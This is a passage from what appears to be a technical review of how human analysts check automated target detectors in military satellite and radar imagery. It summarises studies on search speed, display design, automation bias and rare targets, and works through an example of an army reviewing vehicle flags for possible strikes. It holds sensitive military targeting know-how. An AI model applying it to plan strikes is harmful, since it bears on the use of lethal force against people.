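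Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best level of review lies between none and all. Their equations don't support this, because both error rates change linearly with the share of alerts reviewed. If each type of error does a fixed amount of harm and review time is ignored, the army should review everything when a miss is less than about 68 times as bad as a false positive, and nothing when it is worse. A level in between could be best if analysts took the most doubtful alerts first or became less accurate under load, but the simulation includes neither. It also uses invented detectors and an analyst whose performance never changes, so its percentages are not evidence about imagery.

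### A measured search for missile sites

The largest published time saving in a military image search comes from the University of Missouri. *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) compared people searching satellite images by eye with people checking a detector's candidates. The study area in south-eastern China had about 94,000 square kilometres of land and 16 known missile sites, two of them newly found by the people who searched by eye.

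The team trained the detector on 94 Chinese sites outside the area, then used it to scan 88,600 square kilometres in overlapping squares. Software grouped neighbouring detections and ranked the groups, leaving about 2,100 candidates to check.

| Searchers | People | Average time | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By eye, about 700 hours' experience | 3 | 60 hours | 85% | 95% |
| With the detector, no experience | 4 | 42 minutes | 86% | 95% |
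| With the detector, 1,000 hours or more | 2 | 43 minutes | 94% | 100% |

After allowing for the slightly smaller area, Marcum and colleagues put the novices' speed gain at about 81 times. They also measured errors, which makes the result much more useful than a time alone. But with 16 sites, each site counts for about six percentage points, so the nearly identical averages are weak evidence of equal accuracy. One novice found only 11 sites. One of the two experienced searchers was an author of the article and had prepared the briefing materials.

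The 42 minutes also exclude the machine's time. Scanning the area took about 13 hours on four graphics processors, not counting the time to prepare the images and train the detector. Including the scan, the assisted search was at most about four times as fast as one person searching by eye. More processors would shorten the scan, and processors have become much faster since 2017, but an army that needs results quickly should count both the machine's time and the analyst's.

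When working with the detector, all six reviewers missed the same site, one of 16, because it never appeared on their screens. The detector had given the site a score of 99.999%, which would have counted as a hit in a test of the detector alone. But it had done so in only a single square, and the grouping software discarded isolated detections as noise.

The reviewers spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each candidate. At that speed, one analyst would clear the army's 1,600 tiles in about half an hour instead of 13 hours. But a missile site is easier to judge than a tank, because its ring of launch pads can fill most of a 256-metre square, while a tank is 14 pixels long and may be under trees. So the army can't plan its staffing from published search times and has to time its own analysts on its own targets.

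### Triage by brain signals

Before detectors were good enough for this work, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, funded a different way to speed up searching. An analyst watches small pieces of a satellite image flash past at about ten a second while electrodes on her scalp record her brain activity. A target tends to produce a distinctive voltage change within a few hundred milliseconds, before she can press a key. Software finds these changes and marks the matching places on the full image so that she can return to them later.

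Seven military analysts searched for missile sites using a system that combined their brain signals with key presses, giving the brain signals twice the weight. Mathan, Erdogmus and colleagues (2008) report in *Rapid image analysis using neural signals* that the analysts covered 0.86 square kilometres a second with this system, nearly six times the 0.15 they covered with ordinary mapping software.

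In the same test, analysts detected 96% of targets with the new method and 87% without it, and they averaged 3.9 false positives with the new method compared with 0.8 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only seven analysts, this doesn't show that accuracy was the same, and the rise in false positives might well be real.

The reported speed is just the speed of the display. Each piece covered 0.09 square kilometres, and six analysts saw ten pieces a second while one saw about seven, so the display ran at an average of 0.86 square kilometres a second. That figure leaves out the pauses between the five-second bursts and the time to check the marked places afterwards. The advantage over unaided search also depends on how slowly people search by eye. The students in Missouri covered about 0.43 square kilometres a second that way, nearly three times the military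 analysts' unaided rate, though on different images.

The army in the example might want a person to glance at the 98,400 tiles that the detector discards. At the reported speed, one person could cover all ten squares in about eight hours. But a glance works only for objects that look familiar. In *Through A Scanner Quickly*, Trumbo, Matzen and colleagues showed twelve airport screeners bursts of 50 X-ray images at ten a second. Half the threats were weapons with a typical shape. These produced a clear brain signal, and in views from above the screeners noticed them in 98% of bursts. Weapons without a typical shape produced no usable signal, and the screeners noticed them in only 39% of bursts. Because the screeners also reported a threat in about 25% of the bursts that had none, they did little better than guessing on these weapons.

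Camouflaged vehicles and new types of vehicle have no familiar look either, so a glance would be least useful for finding them. The army most needs help with these vehicles, because the detector is most likely to have discarded them. Targets away from the centre of the picture are also difficult, because a tenth of a second leaves no time to move the eyes.

AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported that DARPA expected to finish the programme's third and final phase and hand the programme to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The planned handover does not show that analysts ever used the system routinely.

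### Moving tasks between analyst and machine

Another approach is to move tasks between the analyst and software during the shift. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations* describes a tool that researchers at Wright State Research Institute built for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Their "autonomous manager" monitors how well each task is going and takes physiological measurements of the analyst's workload. When she is overloaded, it gives some of her tasks to software and can return them later.

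The researchers tested the tool's decision rules only in simulation. They looked at how much the tool improved performance across tasks, but the summary gives no figures for the gain and does not separate speed from errors. The simulation also can't show whether a real analyst would lose track of tasks that come and go.

The idea makes sense for routine work such as copying text between systems, which the summary says software already does. It is riskier for contested images. The analyst is busiest when many doubtful tiles arrive, and the tool would then send some of them back to the detector that couldn't settle them, which amounts to dropping or accepting them by default. The tool should therefore take over the analyst's paperwork before any of her images.

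The best recent evidence of saved labour still comes from medicine. The Swedish mammography trial described earlier cut reading by 44%, and it measured missed cancers as well as working time. The 2026 baggage experiment described below also measured both misses and time, but it found no reliable difference in response times between displays.

### Boxes or shading

Once a tile is open, the screen usually marks the detector's finding with a box, which looks the same whether the detector was nearly certain or barely over the threshold. In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (2016), Ronald Kneusel and Michael Mozer of the University of Colorado tested an alternative that tints the image red, more strongly where the detector is more confident. They ran seven experiments, four with arrays of handwritten digits and three with satellite images.

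In the satellite experiments, members of the public looked for a McDonald's restaurant in pictures of American towns. The detector drew an average of six boxes per image, so at least five were wrong. In one experiment, 84 people searched images that always contained a restaurant, each using two of three displays (a plain image, boxes or shading). Shading cut the typical search time from 9.7 seconds with a plain image to 5.4, and from 7.4 seconds with boxes to 5.2.

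The other two experiments, with 90 people each, included images without a restaurant, so people could miss one by giving up.

| Display | Restaurants found, with a buzzer after each wrong click | Restaurants found, with one final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain image | 44% | 18% |
| Boxes | 63% | 29% |
| Shading | 71% | 34% |

The version with one final answer is closer to an analyst's work, because nothing alerts an analyst when she picks the wrong building. In that version, both boxes and shading also led people to report more restaurants that weren't there. Average sensitivity (d′), which accounts for both misses and false alarms, was 2.07 for plain images, 2.45 for boxes and 2.60 for shading. Both kinds of mark clearly improved sensitivity, but the advantage of shading over boxes was only marginally significant.

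Shading also slowed people down. When an image contained no restaurant, they spent 11.3 seconds on it with shading and 9.6 with boxes. More than 96% of the tiles in the army's queue are empty. If shading slowed the army's analysts by the same proportion, it would add more than two hours to the 13 hours.

The participants were novices, and Kneusel and Mozer say it is unclear how much experts would gain. Their shading followed the detector's probability directly. In the army's queue, more than nine tiles in ten have a probability below 10%, so nearly all would show only a faint tint on the same scale. The army would have to stretch the scale, and the analyst could then mistake a strong tint for a high probability.

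### Two messages, four messages or a hidden image

The X-ray experiment by Zhou, whose simulated screening aid served as an example earlier, compared ways to word the machine's answer. A binary alarm said "danger" or "safe". A graded alarm added "warning" and "possible safe" for less certain cases. A third version hid every image that the aid judged safe, leaving people to check only the rest. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, which the paper calls its reliability. (This is plain accuracy, not precision.)

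The analysis included 18 of the 21 students who took part, six at each level of accuracy. Each student judged 100 images with each alarm. The table shows their sensitivity with the binary alarm, calculated from the reported gains over the aid.

| Aid's accuracy | Aid alone (d′) | Person with binary alarm (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | about 1.8 |
| 80% | 1.68 | about 2.4 |
| 90% | 2.56 | about 2.8 |

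Sensitivity with the graded alarm rose between 70% and 80% but fell to 1.87 at 90%, well below that of the aid alone, so the students would have done better to accept every answer the aid gave. The two alarms did not differ significantly at 70% or 80%. Zhou suggests that extra messages add confusion when the aid is nearly always right, and recommends a graded alarm for weak aids and a binary one for strong aids.

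The evidence supports only part of that advice. The poor result for the graded alarm at 90% comes from six students, and the graded alarm's advantage with a weak aid is in preference, not measured accuracy. The paper explains the exclusion of only one of the three missing participants, who was less accurate than the aid. In groups this small, the choice of whom to exclude can change the result.

The army hides "safe" images when it discards 98,400 tiles, but Zhou measured only how much people trusted this version. With the 90% aid, this version received the highest ratings on all five aspects of trust, although only one difference was significant. That aid hides 66 of every 100 images, including three of the 30 that contain a forbidden item. Analysts can't find those three by checking the remaining images more carefully, so their confidence in such a system is not evidence that it misses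 few items.

### Wrong marks and missing marks

A detector can leave out a mark or put one in the wrong place. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues compared the two errors in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (2018). They had 140 students and online workers click on tanks in simulated grassland, where software placed a tank icon above objects. For one group the software left some tanks unmarked, and for the other it marked every tank but also some houses. The share of correct marks ranged from 25% to 100%.

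Missing icons did little harm. People searched longer and still found the tanks, even when the software marked only a quarter of them. False icons did much more harm, and even a few made people miss more tanks than they did with no icons. Across the experiment, people with false icons were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people with missing icons, and twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank. They also spent less time on each scene as the number of false icons increased. Both effects on accuracy were stronger for distant tanks. The two groups trusted the software about equally, so people apparently did not notice how much the false icons reduced their accuracy.

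The design exaggerates the contrast, because each false icon replaced a tank. At the lowest level, people with false icons had nine tanks to find in nine scenes, while those with missing icons had 36. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so the scarcity of tanks may have caused some of the extra misses. The scenes were also simple, and nothing hid the tanks.

Still, the result suggests that showing an analyst all 1,600 flags on one map could distract her. Only 59 of them would mark vehicles, far below the lowest share in the experiment. Opening the tiles one at a time keeps false marks on other tiles out of her view.

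### Laying out the screen

The order of the queue matters most, and it is very easy to change. If all 1,600 tiles arrive at once and one analyst opens them at random, a vehicle goes unseen for nearly seven hours on average. If she opens the highest-scoring tiles first, the average falls to just under three hours. The order should also reflect how valuable a find would be and how soon it would be out of date. A tile with a 5% chance of holding a launcher should come before one with a 20% chance of holding a lorry if finding the launcher is worth ten times as much.

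An analyst who knows that the queue runs from high scores to low can estimate a tile's score from its position, even if the screen hides the score. A reasonable compromise is to split the queue into the top 400 tiles and the remaining 1,200, and shuffle each part. The average vehicle then waits about 3.6 hours for review, some 50 minutes longer than in strict score order, but the analyst learns much less about each tile's score.

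Confidence levels are more useful in the finished report than on the review screen, where nearly every tile in the queue would show the same cautious message. The radiologists described earlier also used intermediate probabilities badly. The commander who receives the report needs to know whether the detector alone accepted a finding, one or two analysts confirmed it, or nobody looked at the image.

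Analysts should be able to see a candidate's surroundings with one key press. The screen in the Missouri study showed each candidate beside a view of the surrounding 1,280 metres, with a key to zoom in. Reviewers could accept or reject a candidate with a single key press and go back with another, which matters because people who press the same key hundreds of times make slips. The study didn't test these features separately. For vehicles, last week's picture should open at the same scale and position as the current one, so that the analyst doesn't spend her 30 seconds lining up the two images.

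Whether the analyst should judge an image before seeing the machine's answer is harder to settle. Kneusel and Mozer describe a 2004 study in which radiologists did worse when marks appeared together with the image, mainly because they missed more tumours outside the marks. Marks that appeared after a first judgement had little effect. In the restaurant experiments, however, marks that appeared from the start nearly doubled the share of targets found. The army's tiles are about the same size in pixels as those images, and a tank is much smaller than a restaurant, so an analyst with no marks would probably miss many vehicles.

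On the first look, the army can use a small neutral mark to show the analyst where the candidate is, and hide the detector's confidence score. She should also be able to switch the mark off and search the rest of the tile. A second analyst then checks the roughly 124 tiles a day that the first confirms. She should judge each tile without the mark, then see the mark and have a chance to revise her answer. If this takes ten extra seconds a tile, it adds about 20 minutes a day, compared with nearly four and a half hours for the whole queue. The army should also mix in some tiles that the first analyst rejected, because otherwise the second will know that every tile she opens was already confirmed.

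## How reliable analysts are when they check machine output

So far, the army's analyst has had fixed error rates, confirming 80% of the vehicles in her queue and wrongly confirming 5% of the empty tiles. Real analysts' error rates change with what they know about the detector, as Setter, Marciano and colleagues found when they tested 12 expert SAR image analysts from the Israeli Air Force (*The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system*).

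Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, some targets and the rest distractors. The analysts clicked on every object they took for a target. In half the blocks of images, red rectangles marked the objects that a simulated detector had picked out. The rectangles had a precision of 80%, 50% or 33%, and the researchers told the analysts which. For comparison, the analysts also judged mirror images without rectangles.

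| Precision of the marks | Hit rate with marks | Hit rate without | False-positive rate with marks | False-positive rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71.0% | 57.6% | 27.3% | 17.7% |
| 50% | 68.6% | 69.1% | 23.3% | 23.6% |
| 33% | 52.4% | 65.9% | 20.8% | 25.8% |

The analysts found more targets but also clicked on more distractors with the best marks, and did less of both with the worst. Better discrimination would have raised hits without raising false positives, so this pattern suggests a change in the response criterion, the analysts' own threshold for reporting a target. The average rates imply that the criterion became about 0.34 standard deviations laxer with the best marks and 0.26 stricter with the worst. Setter and colleagues found no significant effect of precision on d′, a measure of discrimination, and concluded that the marks changed the analysts' willingness to report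 a target, not their ability to recognise one.

The data support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in ability, and the researchers tested whether the change in d′ differed between the three levels of precision, not whether marks helped at all. The published averages of d′ rose by 0.2 or more with both the best and the worst marks. For the worst marks, however, the average hit and false-positive rates imply a fall, so the direction of the change depends on the method of averaging. Unaided hit rates also varied by more than 11 percentage points between blocks, nearly as much as the largest effect. The researchers also told participants the precision, which an army seldom knows when it has just moved its detector to new ground.

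Without an aid, these experts missed between 31% and 42% of the targets, whereas the people who searched photographs for missile sites by eye missed about 15%. Turner (1995), in *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task*, measured how well 12 people found ground targets in infrared video from low-flying aircraft. They did worse as the distance grew, and the decline was steeper in humid air. An army therefore has to test both its analysts and its detector on local images.

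### Compliance and reliance

People can depend on a detector in two ways. Compliance means acting on an alert, as when an analyst confirms a tile because the detector flagged it. Reliance means relaxing when there is no alert, as when she ignores the parts of a tile without boxes. False positives reduce compliance (the "cry-wolf" effect), and misses reduce reliance. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007) points out that compliance and reliance usually change at the same time, because moving a threshold trades one kind of error for the other.

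*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) compared two aids that were each 60% reliable. One had a low threshold and gave false alerts, while the other had a high threshold and missed problems. People using the aid that missed problems looked away from their ground-surveillance task. People using the aid that gave false alerts were slower to respond when an alert came.

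Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, describe a later drone simulator in which an aid searched for military targets alongside the operator. They report that an aid that was only 60% reliable still improved performance on this difficult task. However, directing people's attention to an aid prone to false alarms made the human and machine perform worse together.

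Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) asked in the subtitle of *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* whether false alarms are worse than misses. The tank-icon experiment described earlier suggests that they are, since false icons did far more damage than missing ones. But in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made the two kinds of error equally noticeable to 68 people monitoring simulated drones, and both lowered trust by similar amounts. False alarms may have done more harm in older experiments partly because they were easier to notice. Compliance and reliance still moved in opposite directions, as the theory predicts.

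The main contrary evidence comes from Sandia National Laboratories. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues studied visual search to help nuclear inspectors. Online volunteers looked for a letter T among similar shapes, with or without boxes drawn by a simulated detector. Without boxes, they correctly judged 90% of the images without a T but only 72% of those with one. Boxes improved overall accuracy even when the detector was right only half the time, perhaps because a correct box shows people where to look.

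As the simulated detector became more accurate, the volunteers caught fewer of its remaining errors. They were also worse at catching its misses than its false positives. To reject a false box they only had to look inside it, but to find an unmarked T they had to search the whole picture. In many cases they missed more than half of the unmarked targets.

Differences between the tasks help reconcile these results. False positives do the most harm when each one pulls a busy operator away from another job, or when false marks compete with real targets in the same scene. Misses do the most harm when checking a mark is quick and searching is slow, and the army's review queue is closer to this case. Analysts can't catch misses in the discarded tiles, however vigilant they are, because they never see those tiles.

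Gastelum and colleagues recommend lowering detection thresholds, because people can dismiss false positives more easily than they can find misses. But when targets are rare, a lower threshold can add many hours of review. In the army's ten squares, lowering it enough to raise the detector's hit rate from 80% to 95% would add about 7,200 false positives, or 60 hours of review, a day. An analyst who faced such a queue might well stop taking flags seriously.

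The popular rule of thumb that aids help only when they are at least 70% reliable is also a poor guide. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017) attributes the rule to earlier reviews, but the figure comes from pooling very different studies. The experiments with aids at 60% and 50% reliability give further reason to doubt it. The rule also depends on what "reliable" means, since the army's detector has 98% accuracy but only 5% precision.

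### When targets are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if their eyesight and skill are unchanged. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It happens partly because people stop searching sooner when they almost never find anything. They also require stronger evidence before reporting a target, because nearly every report would be wrong.

A stricter criterion can be rational, because the cost rule for the detector's threshold applies to people too. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a psychology article, gives the form it takes when both kinds of error count equally:

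c = ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

Here p is again the base rate, and c is the distance from the midpoint between the two score curves, in standard deviations. The army's analyst has a d′ of about 2.5. If she tried only to make as few errors as possible, her rates would be:

| Share of tiles with a vehicle | Hit rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 11% |
| 3.7% (the review queue) | 47% | 0.5% |
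| 0.1% (all tiles) | 6% | 0.003% |

The analyst is equally skilled in every row. The figures are calculated rather than measured, and real analysts may adjust less. But the figures show that a careful analyst can miss most vehicles if nobody has told her that a miss is worse than a false report.

Machine filtering helps by raising the share of tiles with a vehicle from 0.1% to 3.7%, but that still leaves 26 empty tiles for every vehicle. The army would have to raise its threshold to about 3.4 for half the flagged tiles to contain a vehicle, and it would then miss two-thirds of the vehicles. Filtering also removes the empty tiles that are easiest to reject, so the analyst's sensitivity may be lower on the tiles that remain. A better detector also makes misses rarer, and the volunteers at Sandia became worse at finding misses when they were rarer.

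An army could raise the share of tiles with vehicles in the queue by adding old tiles known to contain them. Adding about 110 a day would bring the share to 10% and take nearly an hour of analyst time. Analysts would probably then report vehicles on weaker evidence, so they would find more real vehicles but also mistakenly report vehicles in more empty tiles.

### Stricter thresholds leave harder false positives

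*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested how the threshold set in face recognition software affects the people who check its results. The study used pairs of photographs of different people that commercial software had wrongly matched. The software's false-positive rate ranged from one in a thousand comparisons at the loosest threshold to one in a million at the strictest. The researchers sorted the wrong matches into three groups by the software's similarity score, then asked 801 untrained volunteers whether each pair showed the same person.

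| Where the wrong match scored, by the software's false-positive rate | Wrong matches people accepted | Human d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 |
| Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 |

Strict thresholds leave only the pairs that the software scores as most similar, and these also tend to look alike to people. Edakoth and colleagues warn that stricter settings therefore weaken human oversight. The total number of errors still falls, however. In a million comparisons of different people, a threshold that lets through one in 1,000 produces 1,000 wrong matches, and reviewers at these rates would accept about 90 of them. A threshold that lets through one in 100,000 produces ten wrong matches, and reviewers would accept about two.

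Human results also differed between the four programs, although the programs were about equally accurate. Among the highest-scoring wrong matches, human d′ ranged from 1.06 to 1.44 depending on the program. A buyer should therefore test a program together with its reviewers. But each program contributed only three pairs of faces to each group, so a few unusual lookalikes could have produced much of the difference, no matter how many people judged them.

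The volunteers did not see the software's decision, so automation bias did not affect their answers. They worked with good photographs. Nine of the 12 pairs each volunteer saw showed different people, which may have made them more likely to answer "different". They recognised only 67% of the pairs that showed the same person.

If the findings on faces also apply to vehicles, the analyst's 5% false-positive rate will not hold across the whole queue. Suppose the army raises its lower threshold to 2.68, which cuts the queue to 400 tiles, and her false-positive rate rises from 5% to 12.5%. She will wrongly confirm about 45 tiles a day, compared with 77 before. The number of false positives in the reports will still fall, but by much less than the cut in the queue suggests.

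### Following the machine's advice

In most real systems, the reviewer does see the machine's answer. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can leave people who are formally in charge of a system unable to control it meaningfully.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

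The probability of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

Switching can be reasonable. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following advice, especially from an adviser with "extensive testing and training". The experiment is therefore better evidence of who will change their mind than of how much harm the machine's errors do.

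*What is Human in Judgment?* measures how often people switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice. It compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. On the easier aircraft, the cadets made such a switch in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8% and 18%.

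The paper also reports that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of trials, and calls this algorithm aversion. Those figures probably overstate the problem, because the analysis counts anyone who did not switch after correct advice as having rejected it, and many of those people may already have been right. The analysis seems to include such cases, since its number of trials is about what one would expect if it covered every easier trial with AI advice.

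Both kinds of error have led to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected the identification.

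Teaching analysts to distrust the machine could replace one error with another. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that having a person oversee a machine is not a safeguard by itself, and that intervention can make things worse. US Navy pilots keep their hands off the controls of an F/A-18 during a catapult launch because the flight computer is more reliable. That example supports automation only where testing has shown that the machine is better, which is harder to show for a detector whose accuracy changes with the terrain.

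### The ideal use of an aid

An analyst who used a detector perfectly would neither follow it nor ignore it. She would have one criterion for images it flags and a stricter one for images it doesn't. The same formula gives both criteria if p is the share of targets among flagged images in one case and among unflagged images in the other. Her overall hit rate is then a weighted average:

hit rate = h₁ × A + h₂ × (1 − A)

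Here A is the detector's hit rate, h₁ is the analyst's hit rate on flagged images and h₂ is her hit rate on unflagged ones. Her overall false-positive rate is calculated the same way, using the detector's false-positive rate.

The analyst needs one criterion for the review queue and a stricter one for the discarded tiles. By the army's figures, the odds against a vehicle in the queue are 26 to 1, and hit and false-positive rates of 80% and 5% are ideal if a miss is about ten times as bad as a false report. If she applied the same criterion to the 98,400 discarded tiles, she would find 16 of the 20 vehicles there but report about 4,900 empty tiles. With the ideal criterion for those tiles, she would find only two of the vehicles and report about nine empty tiles. That review would take 820 hours a day, so the army gives up very little by not doing it.

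For the best possible combination of a person and an aid, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives an approximation by Meyer and Kuchar:

combined d′ = √(person² + aid² − 0.3 × person × aid)

Here "person" and "aid" stand for their separate d′ values. If the analyst's d′ is 2.5 and the detector's is 3, the combined value is 3.6. The 68 vehicles and 84 false positives in the army's reports also correspond to a d′ of about 3.6. The worked example therefore assumes almost ideal teamwork, in which the analyst's errors are unrelated to the detector's and her criterion stays constant.

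People usually fall short of this. The radiologists described earlier gained nothing on average from a machine that was more accurate than most of them. The Israeli analysts may have adjusted too little. When the precision of the marks rose from 33% to 80%, analysts with a d′ of about 1.4 should have loosened their criterion for marked objects by about 1.5 standard deviations. After allowing for the unaided blocks, their overall criterion moved by about 0.6, but that figure mixes marked and unmarked objects, so the comparison is only suggestive.

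### What review changes in the army's reports

The analysts' error rates strongly affect how much review improves the army's daily reports. The first row shows the detector alone at a threshold of 2.16, and the last two rows apply the Israeli experts' error rates to the same tiles.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-positive rate | Vehicles reported | False positives reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80 | about 1,545 |
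| Analyst in the example | 80% | 5% | 68 | about 84 |
| SAR experts without marks (average) | 64% | 22% | 59 | about 350 |
| SAR experts with 33% precision | 52% | 21% | 52 | about 330 |

The analyst in the example removes about 1,460 false positives but also wrongly rejects 12 real vehicles, or one for every 120 or so false positives removed. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the report may lead to a strike. But if a detection only triggers another sensor pass and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false positive, the review does more harm than good, and the flags should go straight to the sensor.

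The experts' rates make review look much less effective. The comparison is rough because the experts' images contained many targets, and the distractors may have been harder to reject than the army's empty tiles. But the army's queue has a precision far below 33%, which could make its analysts even stricter.

### Training, stated precision and second readers

The evidence that training helps is encouraging but indirect. Gastelum and colleagues asked a small number of nuclear specialists and a larger group of novices to find cooling towers in photographs, using an aid that was right 80% of the time. When the aid was wrong, the novices did worse than they did with no aid, but the specialists did not. The specialists could already tell a cooling tower from a chimney, so the result supports teaching analysts to recognise vehicles more than lecturing them about bias.

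The West Point comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training either. The cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the civilians, and 55% of those invited did not complete the survey. Experience doesn't always make people more reliable. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system, but also a study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones, meaning they more often failed to act because the automation gave no warning. Exercises for analysts should therefore include targets that the detector missed as well as false positives.

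Setter and colleagues recommend telling analysts how reliable the detector is. The cadets switched answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when told it was still in testing, while the matched civilians made almost no distinction. But a stated precision of 3.7% could push an analyst towards rejecting nearly everything, so the army should also tell her how serious a miss is. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false report, she should confirm any tile that she thinks has at least a one in 11 chance of containing a vehicle. The precision figure must also be local and current, because a change such as the snowfall described earlier would make an old one misleading.

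Adding an independent second analyst has the most predictable effect, which depends on the rule for combining the two answers. The second check described earlier requires both analysts to confirm a tile, but the army could instead report any tile that either one confirms. The figures again assume equal error rates and unrelated errors.

| Rule | Vehicles reported | False positives reported | Extra analyst time |
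|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst decides | 68 | about 84 | none |
| Both must confirm | 59 | about 11 | 1 hour |
| Either can confirm | 78 | about 157 | 12 hours |

Accepting a confirmation from either analyst adds about as many vehicles and false positives as requiring both to agree removes. Leaving analyst time aside, the army should accept either analyst's confirmation if a miss is more than about eight times as bad as a false report, and require both if it is less than that.

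The low-prevalence effect changes this comparison. If the second analyst checks only tiles that the first confirmed, 38% of them contain a vehicle, so rarity is hardly a problem. If she checks only tiles that the first rejected, fewer than 1% do, and she will probably find fewer of the vehicles the first analyst missed than the table suggests. Having both analysts check the whole queue without seeing each other's answers keeps the share at 3.7% but takes about an hour longer.

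## Measuring errors once the system is in use

The army in the example knows that its ten squares contain 100 vehicles, that the detector discards 20 of them, and that the analyst confirms 80% of those she sees. A real army has to estimate such figures while the system is running. False positives are much easier to count than misses, because someone who checks an alert will find out if it was false, but nothing prompts anyone to look for misses in the images that nobody opened.

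An army can know its precision in the field without knowing its miss rate. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025), speaking as director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), referred to "the millions of detects we get a day". Carefully checking a random sample of 3,000 would give their precision to within two percentage points. It would not measure the miss rate, because 80 correct detections could be 80 out of 100 vehicles or 80 out of 400.

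Even the precision figure depends on who does the checking. The army's analyst confirms 124 of the 1,600 tiles in her queue, or 7.8%, but 77 of those confirmations are wrong, and only 3.7% of the tiles contain a vehicle. If the army knows her error rates, it can correct the figure with the formula it used to estimate the base rate from flagged tiles, which gives (7.8 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 3.7%.

### Checking a sample of the discarded tiles

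The direct way to count misses is to open some of the 98,400 tiles that the detector discards each day. If the army drew 3,000 of them at random, reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take 25 hours, nearly twice as long as reviewing the whole queue. Such a sample would contain 0.6 vehicles on average, and 54% of such samples would contain none.

A sample of discarded tiles can contain no vehicles even when the detector has missed many. If a share q of the discarded tiles held a vehicle, a sample of n tiles would contain none with probability (1 − q)^n. That probability falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper limit on that share. For a sample of 3,000 tiles, the limit is 0.1%, or about 98 missed vehicles. Since the detector flags 80 vehicles, its hit rate could be anything from 45% to 100%.

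This assumes that whoever checks the sample makes no mistakes. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the analyst would report vehicles in about 150 of the 3,000 tiles, nearly all of them empty. Most discarded tiles are easier to reject than those in her queue, so her rate would probably be lower, but it would have to fall below about one in 6,000 before real misses outnumbered false alarms. Every apparent miss therefore needs confirmation from another image or source.

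Checking 100 tiles a day takes only 50 minutes. A year of these checks would find about seven vehicles, enough for a rough estimate, but by then the seasons will have changed and the army will probably have replaced the detector.

The army can find more misses by looking where they are most likely. In the example, 15 of the 20 discarded vehicles score between 1.36 and 2.16, in a band of about 7,200 tiles just below the threshold. The other five are scattered among 91,000 tiles with lower scores.

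| Where the 3,000 checks go | Vehicles found on average | Upper limit on vehicles scoring below 1.36, if the check finds none there |
|---|---|---|
| All discarded tiles | 0.6 | about 98 |
| Only scores from 1.36 to 2.16 | 6.2 | no limit |
| 2,000 in that band, 1,000 below it | 4.2 | about 270 |

Finding six vehicles in 3,000 tiles from the band would put the number there between 8 and 27, which is much more useful than finding none. But checking only the band would not reveal vehicles that the detector does not recognise at all. If the enemy moved 50 vehicles under a new kind of net and they all scored below 1, the army would still estimate about 15 misses a day.

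The army should therefore check some of the lowest-scoring tiles, even though it will nearly always find nothing there. To combine the results, it multiplies each find by the number of tiles that the checked tile represents. With the split in the last row, a vehicle found in the band counts as 3.6 vehicles and one found below it counts as 91, so a single find among the low scores can change the estimate greatly. The army should pool these checks over weeks. Checking 1,000 tiles a day for thirty days would take 250 hours and, if no vehicles were found, would lower the limit from 270 vehicles a day to about nine.

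### Planted test images

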